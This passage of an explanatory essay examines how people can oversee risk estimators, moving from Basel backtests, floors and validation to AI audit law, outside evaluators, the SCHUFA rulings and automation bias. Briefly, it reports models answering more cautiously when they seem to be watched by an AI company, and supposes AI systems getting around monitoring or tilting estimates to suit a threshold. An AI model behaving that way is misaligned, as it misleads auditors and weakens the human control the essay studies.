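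The requirement rises with a multiplier, which is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 in the red zone. The Committee chose the steps to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. Under a normal distribution, a bank would have to raise its loss figure by about 14% to bring that rate down to 1%. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 raises the multiplier by 13%.

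However, the multiplier scale stops at 2.00. A bank that reports half its true risk will almost certainly land in the red zone, where the multiplier is a third higher, but the multiplier applies to a figure half the size. The bank still needs a third less capital than if it had reported honestly, so the deterrent depends on what else the supervisor does.

The test also doesn't account for the size of exceptions, so a model can pass despite failing to predict a few enormous losses. Fee income can hide trading losses, so the Committee has banks count exceptions twice, once using actual results and once using the results they would have had if their positions had stayed fixed overnight. Banks then use the higher count.

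The test makes under-reporting visible, but it did not stop it. Economists have used such exceptions to show that banks under-report more when capital is scarce. The test is harder to apply to loans, because a one-year default estimate takes a year to check. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so a thousand loans in one bad year provide much less evidence than a thousand independent cases.

### Floors

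A floor limits the damage from an estimate that is too low, even if nobody detects the error. The simplest kind sets a minimum for the estimate itself, such as the 0.05% that Basel rules require for companies. That minimum would have had little effect on the German loans that looked safest, because the banks' average estimate for them was already just above it.

Basel rules also require a bank's total capital requirement under its own models to stay above a floor, set as a percentage of what the regulator's standard method would give. Suppose the floor is 70% and the standard method asks for €80,000 on a €1 million loan. If this were the bank's only loan, its model could not bring the requirement below €56,000. In the earlier example of the large company, the requirement was still €65,600 after the bank halved its default estimate, so this floor would not have prevented the cut.

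A floor also makes the capital requirement less sensitive to risk. Once a bank is at the floor, it can replace a safe loan with a risky one without holding more capital if the standard method treats the two alike, so it has a reason to make the risky loan.

Developers could set floors on the estimated risk of AI agents' actions. For example, a system could treat every payment to a new recipient as at least a 0.5% risk, whatever the estimator reports. If the risk limit were below 0.5%, a person would review every such payment.

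### Independent validation

Validators can find errors before outcomes reveal them. For instance, someone who examined the inputs of the first Epic sepsis model might have asked why it used antibiotic orders to predict an illness that doctors treat with antibiotics.

US bank regulators replaced their guidance on such reviews in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They examine the model's design and data, compare its output with real outcomes, and may benchmark it against other models. If the model's performance drifts too far, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it.

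Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. Regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They withdrew several older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

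More importantly for AI oversight, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that used a language model as its risk estimator would have to work out suitable controls itself. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such models.

Validators also can't examine information that never reached the model, such as any doubts that German loan officers left out.

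### Recalibration and bunching

Local recalibration, which adjusts an estimator's numbers to match local outcomes, can remove a steady error if there are enough outcomes. With too few, it can make the estimates worse, as it did for Jev's stock market forecasts. In the audit sample, five harms in 500 cases are consistent with a true risk of about 0.3% to 2.3%, so recalibrating on those cases alone could easily add an error as large as the one it was meant to remove.

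People who suspect that someone is nudging estimates across the limit can look for bunching. Suppose each band of estimates a tenth of a percentage point wide contains about 100 cases, except that the band just below a 1% limit contains 180 and the band just above it contains 20. Chance alone would rarely move either count by more than about 20, so something has probably shifted around 80 cases across the limit. As in the 100-action example, moving the limit would help to show whether rounding caused the bunching.

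The test works only where there is a sharp limit and the estimates move just far enough to get under it. If the limit is 1% and an estimator reports 0.4% instead of 5%, its estimates won't cluster just below the limit. The test would also have been little use against the German banks, because their capital requirement rose smoothly with the estimate and there was no single point where estimates would cluster.

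### A second estimator

Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company revealed information that neither bank's estimates showed alone. Comparing an AI system's estimates with those of a second estimator can do the same if the two make different mistakes.

Comparing two estimators can indicate how many harmful actions both have missed. Suppose they screen the same actions separately, and people then check everything that either one flags. The checks confirm that the first estimator found 60 harmful actions and the second found 50, including 30 that both found. The second found half of the first one's 60. If their mistakes are independent, it probably found about half of all the harmful actions, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 80, so both probably missed about 20.

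Shared training data can make this estimate far too low. Suppose there are another 100 harmful actions of a kind that neither estimator recognizes because the examples they learned from didn't include it. The two lists stay the same, so the calculation still gives an estimate of 20 remaining harmful actions, when the real number is 120.

Shared errors are a serious concern for language models, which learn from much of the same text. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes a similar risk in banking, where common data, assumptions or methods can affect several models at once. A simple statistical model fitted to real outcomes, or a human specialist with access to different records, may therefore be a more useful check than a second language model, even if the language model scores better.

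### Fixing the version

An audit of a risk estimator applies only to the version that people tested. If an audit needs 500 cases close to the risk threshold and an AI agent produces 20 a day, collecting them takes 25 days. If the provider updates the estimator every month, the audit will finish at about the time the next version arrives.

People can avoid this by keeping the version fixed and requiring new approval for any change. Before approving a change, they can compare the old and new versions on the same cases. But this doesn't catch changes in the cases, like those that COVID-19 brought to hospitals. It also delays improvements, and if the rule covers only major updates, somebody has to decide which updates are major.

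### What the law requires of AI developers

SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds, how they use outside assessors, and how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law took its final form in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

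California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to involve outside evaluators. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest estimate could comply even if it were three times too low.

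The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, however dangerous a smaller model might be. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services some of the material for a backtest. The office receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. Officials could compare the two, but the public will see only anonymized totals of incidents. The law also doesn't require developers to state probabilities, and nobody can calculate a Brier score from a phrase like "very unlikely". Even with probabilities,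 catastrophes should be too rare to score. A more useful record would include numerical forecasts of more common events, such as how many times a model will get around its monitoring in the next quarter.

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, recommended that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies verify their claims. That approach makes sense while the companies have most of the expertise, but it depends on verification that California is only starting to build.

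The state took a step in that direction with SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This bars a company from paying for a favorable report, but an auditor that wants repeat business still has some reason to be lenient.

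Illinois went further and will require annual independent audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. At the federal level, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

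### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators have gained access faster than they have gained legal powers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious actors or competitors. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

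Earlier reviews had depended much more on the company's own account. When METR assessed a pilot risk report in 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025), it said that its practices would not have been robust against a developer who tried to game the review. Greater access has since made METR's reviews more independent, and in one of them METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early-warning threshold that the company said it had not crossed.

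Evaluators who have access to evidence can't always publish it. After Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment of how fast AI research is accelerating, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from such a table what is missing, but they still can't check the hidden evidence for errors.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports further doubts from people who study or carry out audits. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to staff more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards worry that auditors who work alongside staff will become reluctant to criticize them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact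 a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

The model can also distort an audit. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognized the user, but that of newer models does not.

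If a model behaves better for auditors than for ordinary users, 500 test cases will understate the risk no matter how carefully people choose the alarm level. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't expect anyone to be watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a sample of past use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Audits of real use still measure existing harms better, but auditors need deliberate tests for harms that haven't begun.

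## Whether the human who sets the threshold is in control

The arrangement assumes that people can keep the decision about how much risk is acceptable and delegate only the factual question of how large the risk is. Even with an honest and well-checked estimator, that works only if the two tasks are separate. Philosophers of science already debated whether they are in the 1950s.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the polio vaccine

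In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory might accept a batch of roller-skate bearings on evidence that would be much too weak for a batch of polio vaccine.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the same example. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report only probabilities. The statement "this vaccine contains no live virus" doesn't show whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose the chance of live virus is 0.5%, and people would tolerate 0.001% for a child and 1% for a monkey. If the scientist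 accepts the batch, a doctor will wrongly use it. If the scientist applies the stricter limit to everyone and rejects the batch, a vet will wrongly throw it away. But if the scientist reports 0.5%, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own limit.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.5%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

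His answer is consistent for someone who just has a degree of belief. It is less convincing for an estimator, which has to give other people a usable number. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a modeler has two defensible methods, one giving a risk of 0.7% and the other 1.2%. The modeler's choice of figure determines whether the risk is within the limit, and the modeler may well choose by asking which mistake would be worse. A fixed rule, such as always averaging the two, would remove that discretion, but whoever chooses the rule also chooses how cautious the estimate will be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

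Jeffrey noticed a similar problem in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped that logic alone could determine the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Someone would still have to choose the formula that turns evidence into a probability, and Carnap himself called that choice a practical decision. The engineer who chooses the prior for Bengio's guardrail makes the same kind of decision.

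### Choices inside the estimate

In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to the value judgments researchers make during an analysis, before they have any result to accept. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how earlier philosophers tried to justify theories by reason and evidence alone but did not manage to exclude values completely. Three choices that go into most risk estimates show how much of Jeffrey's division of labor is still possible given her objection.

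The definition of harm can affect which cases cross the threshold. Suppose 100 patients have the same score. Six of them clearly develop sepsis, and doctors disagree about another four. Counting none of the four gives a risk of 6%, and counting all of them gives 10%. If the alert threshold is 7%, patients with that score get an alert only if all four are counted.

Jeffrey's approach works if the doctors are unsure what happened to the four patients. They can give each a 50% chance of having had sepsis, which makes the estimate 8%, and nobody has to decide which mistake is worse. It doesn't work if the doctors agree on the facts but define sepsis differently. The 6% and 10% figures are then estimates of different things, and their average isn't an estimate of either. The person who sets the threshold has to choose a definition, but in practice a modeler has often already chosen it.

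Choosing a time horizon also changes the question being asked. A constant risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, so a 5% limit allows the activity if the risk is measured over a month but forbids it if the risk is measured over a year. The people who set the limit can easily make this choice themselves by including the period in the limit. The committee behind the 2026 statin guideline did this when it added a 30-year limit to the ten-year one.

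The choice of training data is harder to return to the person who sets the threshold. Suppose borrowers default at a rate of 1% in normal years and 4% in recessions. A model fitted to ten years of data will estimate 1.3% if one of those years was a recession and 1.9% if three were. A lender with a limit of 1.5% would approve these borrowers under the first estimate and refuse them under the second. How often recessions will occur is a question of fact, so in principle the modeler could report a probability for it. But there have been too few recessions to establish how often they will occur, so somebody has to choose which years to include. The lender can at least ask to see the estimate under both choices and, if they fall on opposite sides of the limit, decide which to use.

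Jeffrey was right that whoever is responsible for the decision should weigh the mistakes. But setting the threshold alone doesn't give that person enough control, because changing the definition of the risk, the time horizon or the data can also move a case across it.

### When the score is the decision

A version of this dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the inputs and their weights secret. As a legal defense, it drew the same division of labor as Jeffrey, saying that it only supplied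 information and that its partners made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court was applying Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. They found the effect on OQ significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

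The judges also wanted to close a gap in applicants' right to an explanation. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender generally could not, because it would not have the information.

Under the judgment, such scoring is illegal unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a national or EU law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left the German court to check whether Germany's scoring law met that standard. The German court had serious doubts, because the law covers the use of scores but not their production.

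By choosing the cut-off, the lender controls how many applicants it refuses, but the agency that scores them largely controls which ones. Suppose a lender refuses the riskiest 100 of every 1,000 applicants, and two agencies agree on only 60 of those 100. Switching agencies would change the outcome for 80 people, with 40 newly refused and 40 newly accepted, even though the lender would still refuse 100.

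The judgment sets no figure for how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judges took their account of lenders' behavior from the German court, so a case with different facts could end differently. One way to measure reliance would be to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as researchers did with patients at Stanford. If a bank refuses 95% of the applicants just below the line and 10% of the almost identical applicants just above it, the score is determining the outcome, even if a loan officer signs every refusal.

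### What courts and legislators have done since

In the next major case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. She couldn't tell whether Dun & Bradstreet had used wrong data or a faulty method, or whether the operator had an unusually strict cut-off.

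The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the February 2025 ruling. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests.

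An explanation like this can reveal that somebody else's debt was counted as the customer's, but it can't reveal that the agency's estimates are miscalibrated. If the agency gives a woman a 12% risk of default and she repays, the estimate may still be right, because 88 of every 100 people with that estimate would be expected to repay. Somebody would need the records of many borrowers to show that only 6% of them default, and the ruling gives a customer access only to information about her own case.

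Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed clarifying that companies may rely on an automated decision even where a human could have made it, provided that they meet the article's other conditions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, said this would weaken a key safeguard and reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the proposal. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They now have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission, a stage that White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* calls the trilogue.

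The GDPR gives rights to the person a decision affects, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Those duties will take effect later than planned. The member states gave final approval to a set of changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

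### People at the point of decision

Even when the law requires a person to check the machine, the check may achieve little. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively and add their own errors and biases. They also cite Green (2022), who examined policies that require human oversight, to support the point that people in some settings may be unable to provide it. They are most concerned about oversight that creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

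One common failure is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It can arise without laziness. Suppose one estimate in 1,000 is badly wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes. A reviewer who checks every estimate works about 167 hours, on average, to find one error, while a colleague who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and finishes much sooner. If managers reward speed, reviewers will approve estimates without checking them properly.

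Organizations often count overrides to see whether reviewers are paying attention, but the count can make reviewers look more or less attentive than they are. Suppose an estimator flags 100 loan applications as too risky, 20 of them by mistake, and two reviewers each overturn 20 flags, an override rate of 20%. The first overturns exactly the mistaken flags and leaves no errors. The second chooses flags at random, correcting about four mistakes and making about 16 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 20 to about 32.

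Similarly, a low response rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff are neglecting alerts. Only about 4% of the Boston sepsis alerts correctly predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. A nurse who dismissed 96% of them might be picking out the sick patients perfectly or ignoring the alerts almost entirely. Stanford's comparison of patients on either side of the threshold is better evidence that staff respond usefully, because it measured what happened to the patients.

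Managers can also test reviewers by adding cases with known errors. If a reviewer catches none of 20, managers can be 95% confident that the reviewer would catch fewer than 14% of such errors. But a good result on planted errors doesn't show a reviewer would notice a gradual change. Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding on brain scans starts missing 10% of bleeds instead of 5%. A radiologist who sees one bleed a week would encounter about five misses a year instead of two or three. Someone who followed 1,000 bleeds across a group of hospitals would see 100 misses instead of 50. Gaube and colleagues therefore want several layers of oversight. In their own example of such a tool, doctors review each scan, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for drift.

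In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, similarly described checking individual outputs as inadequate. They wanted firms to remain accountable for the whole process (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

The Financial Stability Board's draft advice for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists human approval of every decision as one option, for cases such as health insurance claims where accuracy matters more than speed. Another option is "human-in-command", in which people decide how much autonomy a system has, set its guardrails and manage its overall impact. Someone who sets a risk threshold has this role.

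The FSB calls oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Accountability mostly provides the incentive. A manager who will lose her job if the estimator fails has a strong incentive to catch the failure, but the threat of dismissal doesn't give her the data she needs to detect it.

### Why setting the limit can be real control

People often delegate measurement without losing control. A legislature sets a speed limit and leaves carmakers to build the speedometers. Changing the limit affects every driver, while a roadside police officer can stop only a few. The limit is also public, so voters can argue about it and hold somebody responsible for it, which nobody can do with thousands of separate judgments by individual loan officers or nurses.

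Involving a person in every decision can also mean the rule is applied less consistently. Language models lost fewer points when researchers applied a fixed cut-off to their stated confidence, and human reviewers may be no better than the models at applying a limit consistently, especially at the end of a shift.

But speed limits work partly because the police have their own radar. If every speedometer read 10% low, a driver who kept to 100 km/h on the dial would be driving at 111, and without radar the legislature might never find out. Speedometer readings also don't change in response to the limit, whereas a bank that gains from low estimates, or an AI system that favors one decision, may adjust its estimates to suit the threshold. The comparison therefore supports delegating the estimate only if people can check it independently and act on what they find.

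### Four questions

Four questions help distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight, in which a person has formal authority but in practice could not change or detect what the estimator determines.

1. Does moving the threshold change outcomes as intended?
2. Would anyone notice if the estimator shifted?
3. Can someone independent contest the number?
4. Can the human stop the system?

People can test whether the threshold works by writing down a prediction before they move it. Suppose 400 of the actions an AI agent proposes each month have estimated risks between 1% and 2%, averaging 1.5%. Lowering the threshold from 2% to 1% should block those 400 and prevent about six harms a month. If harms fall by 20 a month, the estimates in that range were probably much too low. If harms don't fall over several months, the estimates may have been too high, or the agent may have found another way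 to do the same things. People can't make such a prediction if the threshold is really a share of cases that matches staff capacity.

People can detect changes in the estimator by running a fixed set of old cases through it every week. If the estimates change by more than their usual random variation, the estimator has changed. This works even for harms too rare to count, because it doesn't require outcomes. It doesn't detect changes in the incoming cases, so people also need to check outcomes where they can.

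Anyone contesting a risk estimate needs independent evidence and some power to get the estimate corrected. The person affected is well placed to spot a wrong input, while an auditor who sees many cases is better placed to find that the estimates are consistently too low. If an organization lets only one of them challenge estimates, it will miss the errors that only the other can find.

The power to stop a system depends on whether people can still take over its work. The FSB's examples range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people. If a bank has cut its loan officers from 50 to five, switching off its model means turning away most of its customers. A manager who knows this will hesitate to switch it off, even with clear authority to do so.

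### A hospital and a lender

The record on control was mixed at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used the first Epic sepsis model with an alert threshold of 6. Moving the threshold would have changed the number of alerts, but the threshold was not a 6% limit on the risk of sepsis, because the score partly predicted whether doctors would treat the patient. Staff noticed a change when alerts surged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they might well have missed one that left the number of alerts the same. Singh's team published its test of the model three years after Epic released the model.

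The hospital did well on the other two questions. It had its own researchers and records of patient outcomes, so it could challenge Epic's figures without Epic's help. It also switched off the alerts when nurses complained, and doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis as they had before. The hospital therefore had real control over whether to use the model, but much less over what a score of 6 meant.

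If a bank that relies on SCHUFA's scores raises its standards, it will refuse more people, and it can check its own records to see whether the remaining borrowers default less often. But if SCHUFA changed its formula so that the bank rejected a different group of applicants of the same size, the bank's refusal rate would stay the same, and the effect on defaults might take a year or more to appear.

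The bank generally can't contest an individual score, because it lacks the information behind it. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an applicant has a better chance of contesting her score, though mainly by finding errors in her own data. The bank can stop using the scores and assess applicants itself if it still has the staff, but it has little reason to while defaults stay low. It can control its losses from defaults fairly well, but it has almost no control over mistaken refusals, which it is unlikely to learn about unless an applicant complains.
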